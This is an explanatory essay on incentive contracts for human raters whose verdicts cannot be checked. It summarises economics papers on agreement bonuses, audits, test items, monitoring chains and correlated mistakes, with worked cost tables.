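When answers cannot be checked, a lone rater has no reason to work, because the rater knows what each verdict pays before looking at the item. The rater can give whichever verdict pays more, or either one if they pay the same. *Delegated expertise* (Azrieli, 2022) finds that it is typically impossible to motivate a single expert under these conditions. With a second rater, the employer can pay for agreement, but this rewards effort only if both raters work, since matching a peer who guesses is pure luck. At least two raters must therefore put in effort. The paper also proves that if an employer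 can get a group of raters to supply some set of signals, it can get them to supply any more informative set, so asking for more accuracy changes how much the employer must pay but not whether the job can be done.

### Pay only when everyone agrees

In *Monitoring experts*, Azrieli (2021) derives the cheapest contract for the two-answer model, assuming that raters' mistakes are unrelated and that the employer can't impose fines. Each rater earns a bonus only if all raters give the same verdict.

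An example with three raters shows why. Effort costs each of them 10e² dollars, and the employer wants them to be 80% accurate. If it knew the answers, it could get this by paying a $6 bonus for each right verdict. Suppose it instead pays each rater for matching one peer, who is right 80% of the time. A right verdict matches the peer's 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so being right raises the chance of the bonus by 60 percentage points. The bonus must therefore be $6/0.6 = $10, and the employer pays it on 68% of items.

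Now suppose a rater must match both peers to earn the bonus. A right verdict matches both 64% of the time and a wrong one 4%. The difference is again 60 points, so the bonus is still $10, but the employer pays it on only 52% of items. Unanimous peers are the strongest available evidence of the right answer, so a bonus paid only for matching them rewards accuracy the most per dollar.

If the two answers are equally likely to be the better one and n raters each put in effort e, a rater's average pay is

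c′(e) × (aⁿ + bⁿ) / (aⁿ⁻¹ − bⁿ⁻¹),

where a = 1/2 + e and b = 1/2 − e. At 80% accuracy this gives:

| Raters | Bonus | Average pay each | Total | Total if c(e) = e²/2 | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, answer known later | $6.00 | $4.80 | $4.80 | 0.24 | 80% |
| Two | $10.00 | $6.80 | $13.60 | 0.68 | 80% |
| Three | $10.00 | $5.20 | $15.60 | 0.78 | 90% |
| Five | $14.71 | $4.82 | $24.12 | 1.21 | 94% |

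Without an answer key, the employer pays almost three times as much for the same 80% accuracy. The second rater serves only as a check and adds no accuracy to a choice between two answers, because when two equally good raters disagree, the employer can only toss a coin. A third rater breaks ties and raises accuracy by almost ten percentage points. Total pay rises by only $2, because the first two raters now earn $1.60 less each. With five raters, each earns just two cents more than a rater whose answers the employer can check.

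The bonuses depend on how common each answer is. If 80% of answers are acceptable and 20% flawed, the cheapest contract for two raters pays $10 when both say "acceptable" and $15.63 when both say "flawed". The total payment then averages $15.40. If 99% are acceptable, the total payment averages about $121.

Employers already use simple versions of this contract. Azrieli notes that Mechanical Turk lets them pay workers only for answers that match other workers'. In 2013 the US National Science Foundation ran a pilot in which grant applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and an applicant's own ranking improved if their reviews matched the group's.

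Azrieli shows that when raters dislike risk, an employer with two raters should still pay them only if their answers match. With more than two, it should often pay even without full agreement, so that raters bear the risk of their own mistakes but less of the risk of their peers' mistakes.

### The price of a weak second rater

The second rater adds no accuracy, so an employer might want to ask very little of that rater. The next table keeps the first rater's accuracy at 80% and varies the second's.

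| Second rater's accuracy | First rater's pay | Second rater's pay | Total | Total if the second rater's effort costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $16.80 | $1.87 | $18.67 | $24.27 |
| 63% | $13.34 | $2.50 | $15.84 | $23.36 |
| 70% | $9.30 | $4.13 | $13.43 | $25.83 |
| 74% | $8.05 | $5.15 | $13.20 | $28.66 |
| 80% | $6.80 | $6.80 | $13.60 | $34.00 |

Asking too little of the second rater can raise the total cost. Raising that rater's accuracy from 60% to 74% adds $3.28 to their pay but cuts the first rater's by $8.75, because a match with a better peer is stronger evidence of the first rater's work. Azrieli calls an effort level "dominated" when asking for more would cost less in total. No employer should ask for such a level, however it plans to use the verdicts.

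In the last column, the second rater is less able. The cheapest arrangement then requires only 63% accuracy and costs $23.36 (about 1.17 with the cost curve e²/2), which is 77% more than with two able raters. More than half of the increase goes to the able rater, who earns $13.34 instead of $8.05 for the same work. When answers came out later, the employer could often do best by hiring only the most capable rater, but when answers cannot be checked, the natural rule is to hire the best few.

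Even when raters are equally able, it may be cheaper to set them different targets and pay them differently. In the cheapest pair in the table, one rater has a target of 80% and is paid $8.05, while the other has a target of 74% and is paid $5.15. Azrieli shows that an equal division is often not optimal for an even number of identical raters, so unequal pay need not come from prejudice.

### A few good raters or many weak ones

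Suppose two raters are right 7/8 and 5/8 of the time, and another two are both right 3/4 of the time. Both pairs average 3/4, but Azrieli proves that the unequal pair is more useful for every decision the employer might face. If the employer only has to pick an answer, it is right 87.5% of the time with the unequal pair and 75% with the equal pair. If it wants a probability instead, the average squared error of its estimate is 0.106 with the unequal pair and 0.150 with the equal pair. Three raters at 2/3, with the same total effort, do slightly worse than the equal pair.

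In general, two groups of raters can be compared by listing each group's efforts from highest to lowest and adding them up from the top. If one group's running total is never lower than the other's, that group is at least as informative. The proof moves effort in small steps from the weaker of two raters to the stronger. Taken all the way, this turns two raters who are each right 75% of the time into one who is always right and one who guesses, which is clearly better. Azrieli shows that each step along the way is also an improvement.

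This ranking of information leaves out its price. With the cost curve 10e², the unequal pair costs $19.79 and the equal pair $12.50, because the last errors are the hardest to remove.

When even the first bit of care has a price, however, large groups of weak raters lose on both counts. A rater who does almost nothing must still earn at least c′(0)/2, since that is the least the employer would pay if it knew the answers. A group of n raters therefore costs at least n × c′(0)/2. Two raters who are always right cost 2c′(1/2) and leave nothing more to learn. It follows that the employer should never hire more than

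4c′(1/2) / c′(0)

raters. In Azrieli's example the cost is e²/2 + e, so c′(0) is 1, c′(1/2) is 1.5 and the limit is six. With the same cost curve, six raters who are each right 61% of the time reach about 70% accuracy together. Two raters at 83% do better, and the six cost 68% more.

The best number of raters may be far below this limit. The limit also depends on perfect accuracy having a finite cost, which is doubtful for hard questions. With the cost curve 10e², there is no limit, because the first bit of care costs almost nothing. Such a low starting cost seems unrealistic for most rating jobs, since a rater has to read both answers before forming any opinion.

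Hiring a very large crowd does not remove the extra cost of hidden effort when raters dislike risk. Each rater contributes very little, but a tiny bonus that carries almost no risk is still not enough. Bloedel and Segal (2024) prove this in *The Costly Wisdom of Inattentive Crowds*, for people who choose freely what to pay attention to and an employer that eventually learns the truth. If people care only about average pay, a prediction market, in which they trade bets on the answer, collects the information as cheaply as if the employer could watch them work. If they dislike risk, no scheme comes close to that cost, however large the crowd. An employer that never learns the truth has fewer schemes to choose from, so it can't do any better.

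### The same bonus for any amount of effort

With the cost curve 10e², a rater offered the $10 bonus does best by matching the peer's effort, as at $10 a point under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme. Two raters are therefore in equilibrium if both are 80% accurate, if both are 60% accurate, or if both guess. The same holds for three raters who put in equal effort. So even if the employer correctly calculates that $10 is the right bonus for 80% accuracy, the raters may settle at any other level.

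Raters have some reason to prefer the higher levels, because after the cost of effort, each of two raters keeps $5.90 at 80% accuracy and $5.00 if both guess. But each keeps $10 if both always name the first answer.

Azrieli proves that, for some other cost curves, two or three raters who report honestly have only one equilibrium with positive effort. This holds when the curve's slope starts at zero and rises either faster and faster, as with a cost proportional to e³, or more and more slowly, as with a cost proportional to e^1.5. With two raters, the equilibrium is stable under the e³ cost. If one rater reduces effort by 2%, the other's best reply is to reduce it by about 1%, and effort drifts back to its equilibrium level. Under the e^1.5 cost, the best reply to a 2% reduction is a reduction of about 4%, so a small drop in effort by either rater grows until both make none.

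No contract based on reports alone can remove the equilibrium in which nobody works, but Azrieli describes a way to make it less attractive. In an example with two raters, a target of 75% accuracy and a $10 bonus for matching, the employer adds a third possible report, "challenge". The first rater earns slightly more than $10 by challenging when the second names answer 1, and the second earns the same by challenging when the first names answer 2. If the raters agree always to name answer 1, the first gains by challenging, and if they agree on answer 2, the second does. A few cents added to the other payments keep honest raters from challenging. Idle raters can now do no better than pick at random, which earns them about $5, while careful raters keep about $5.63.

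The extra report helps only when a rater can predict the peer's report well enough. If both raters go by an easy-to-see signal such as length, each knows what the other will report, so a rater gains by challenging, and that agreement breaks up too. If each asks a chatbot whose replies sometimes differ, neither can be sure what the other will report, and a rater may gain nothing by challenging.

### How often to ask for a second opinion

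Two raters must work, but they don't have to judge all the same items. Bohren and Kravitz (2016) study how often an employer should give an item to a second rater in *Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing*. In their model, a rater either guesses or makes an effort that always reveals the right answer.

Much depends on whether raters trust the employer. If they do, it can pay only for checked items, and make the checks as rare and the bonuses as large as it likes. The best contract of this kind pays a rater only if a peer has judged every item in the job and every verdict matches, with larger sums for rarer verdicts. This contract costs little on average, but its payments are absurd in practice. In one of the paper's examples, raters sort images of which 95% are acceptable, and each image takes two cents' worth of effort. If a peer judges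 all ten images in a job, the paper's formula pays a rater a thirtieth of a cent for correctly reporting ten acceptable images and about $2 billion for correctly reporting ten unacceptable ones.

If raters suspect that the employer would hide a second opinion to avoid paying, it has to pay them unless it can show a mismatch. An idle rater then gets away with it whenever nobody checks. Let q be the chance that a peer also judges a given item, π the probability of the likelier answer, and c the cost of effort per item. For a job of J items, a single payment that makes the work worthwhile is

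J × c / (1 − (1 − q(1 − π))^J).

The denominator is the chance of catching a rater who always names the likelier answer. More second opinions lower this payment but mean more raters to pay, and the employer chooses q to balance the two. With 90 cents' worth of effort per item, the best choices are:

| Items in the job | Rated twice, even odds | Cost per item | Rated twice, 95% favourite | Cost per item |
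|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $3.60 | 100% | $36.00 |
| 10 | 27% | $1.26 | 81% | $4.43 |
| 100 | 5% | $0.95 | 28% | $1.29 |

Long jobs save money because a rater loses the pay for the whole job after a single mismatch. Bohren and Kravitz compare this to the rock band Van Halen, whose contract required concert venues to provide a bowl of M&M's with no brown ones or forfeit the show. If the singer found a brown one, the band checked the entire production.

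The rule is too harsh for raters who make honest mistakes. In a job of 100 items at even odds, a peer would judge about nine of them, and two raters who are each right 80% of the time match on all nine only 3% of the time. Bohren and Kravitz mention three remedies: tolerating some mismatches, giving shorter jobs or checking less often. They recommend checking less often for raters who are almost always right, but at 80% accuracy the employer has to tolerate mismatches.

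Suppose two raters judge 500 items each and share 100 of them, without knowing which. Effort again costs 10e² dollars per item. The employer pays each rater $769 if they match on at least 65 of the shared items. If both work hard enough to reach 80% accuracy, each earns about $596 on average for effort that costs $450. The employer gets verdicts on 900 different items for about $1.32 each, compared with $13.60 when two raters judged every item and earned a separate bonus on each. A careful pair misses the threshold more than a fifth of the time. With a threshold of 60, 96% of careful pairs would earn the bonus, but slacking a little would hardly reduce their chance of earning it, so the bonus would have to almost quadruple to keep both raters working as hard.

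### Second opinions, audits or test items

If an expert can settle some of the items, the employer can hire one able rater and audit a sample. When the employer pays item by item and audits a tenth of the items, this costs $4.80 an item plus a tenth of the expert's fee per check. Sending a tenth of the items to a second rater instead costs $7.48 an item in total. The audit is cheaper if the expert charges less than $26.80 per check, which is about five minutes' pay for a $300-an-hour specialist.

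In long jobs, second opinions become much more competitive with audits. One audit gives the employer as much information about an 80% rater's effort as almost four second opinions, so 26 audits could replace the 100 shared items. But with rents this low, the audits are cheaper only if each costs less than about $2.50. Audits still have the advantage of motivating a rater whatever the other raters do.

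Test items work like audits that the employer has already paid for. Bohren and Kravitz prove that second opinions cost less than test items. If two raters judge 100 items each and ten of each rater's items are tests, the employer gets verdicts on 180 new items. If the raters share ten items instead, it gets verdicts on 190. This comparison assumes that a careful peer is as reliable as an answer key. If raters are only 80% accurate, tests are more efficient, because 26 tests for each rater are as effective as 100 shared items. When each rater judges 500 items, the employer then gets verdicts on 948 new items with tests and 900 with sharing, as long as the tests cost nothing to obtain and raters can't recognise them. Bohren and Kravitz also acknowledge that test items can remove the equilibrium in which nobody works.

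### Chains of raters

Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026), in *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, ask how much it costs to rule out idleness. They look for payments that leave each rater no reasonable choice but to work, once the rater has considered what the others could sensibly do.

In their model, raters work on different but related tasks, and the employer knows the answer to one. Suppose a lead engineer has tested one component of a large program and hires people to judge the others. Each component is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and neighbouring components are in the same condition 80% of the time. A rater who puts 90 cents' worth of effort into judging a component always gets the right answer.

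If two components are in the same condition with probability m, the bonus for matching must be c/(m − 1/2). The rater next to the engineer's component needs a bonus of $3 and earns it 80% of the time, so average pay is $2.40. The next component matches the engineer's only 68% of the time, so comparing its rater with the engineer would cost $3.40 on average. But the engineer can instead compare the second rater with the first, who already has a reason to work, as in de Alfaro's layers. That costs $2.40, as does comparing each later rater with the one before. Five raters in a row then cost $12, while comparing each of them directly with the engineer would cost about $31.

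In general, each link costs c(1 + e^(λd)), where d is the distance between neighbouring tasks and λ measures how quickly tasks become less alike as that distance grows. Ichihashi and colleagues prove that the chain is the cheapest arrangement that rules out idleness.

Paying raters for matching the neighbours on both sides is slightly cheaper. With two raters, it costs $4.32 instead of $4.80. However, *Managing Information Production in Teams* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2024) points out that it also creates an equilibrium in which everyone is idle, which paying the extra 48 cents rules out.

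Bohren and Kravitz (2013), in *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable*, reach the opposite conclusion about hierarchies. They find that the employer shouldn't tell raters who is checking whom. Raters who know they will be checked accept slightly lower pay, but those who know a check is unlikely demand much more. For jobs of ten items at even odds, telling them raises the cost from $1.26 to $1.37 an item. The conclusions differ because Bohren and Kravitz need careful work to be one equilibrium, while Ichihashi and colleagues need it to be the only outcome. An employer with reason to fear that raters will all slack off together should therefore pay for the chain.

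With chains, the employer also has a reason to assign work close to what it already knows, because short links cost less, and to neglect unfamiliar work where it might learn more from the raters' verdicts. Ichihashi and colleagues suggest assigning tasks in secret. The raters usually work on very different tasks, but occasionally the employer gives two of them nearly the same task and offers a large bonus for agreement. The raters don't know when this is happening, so they always have a reason to work. As with rare second opinions, the scheme suits raters who trust the employer and don't mind risk.

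### When the best raters make the same mistakes

Azrieli's results on how many raters are needed, and how good they must be, assume that raters' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose instead that a fifth of the items contain a trap, and that each rater has a 40% chance of being right on those items and a 90% chance on the rest. Each rater is still right 80% of the time overall. If extra effort helps equally on both kinds of item, the bonus for full agreement stays at $10, but raters now agree more often, partly because they fall into the same traps.

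| | Total pay, unrelated mistakes | Accuracy | Total pay, with traps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters | $13.60 | 80% | $15.20 | 80% |
| Three raters | $15.60 | 90% | $19.20 | 85% |

The third rater now costs $4 instead of $2 and adds five points instead of ten. The employer can't see the difference from the reports, because more agreement looks like better work.

Hiring the most accurate raters is also not always best when raters share mistakes. Suppose an employer has two raters who are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, and is choosing a third. One candidate is also right 80% of the time, but trained with the first rater and makes all the same mistakes. Hiring this candidate leaves the majority's accuracy at 80%, because the candidate and the first rater always outvote the second. Hiring a candidate who is right only 70% of the time, but whose mistakes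 are unrelated to those of the other two, raises the majority's accuracy to 86%.
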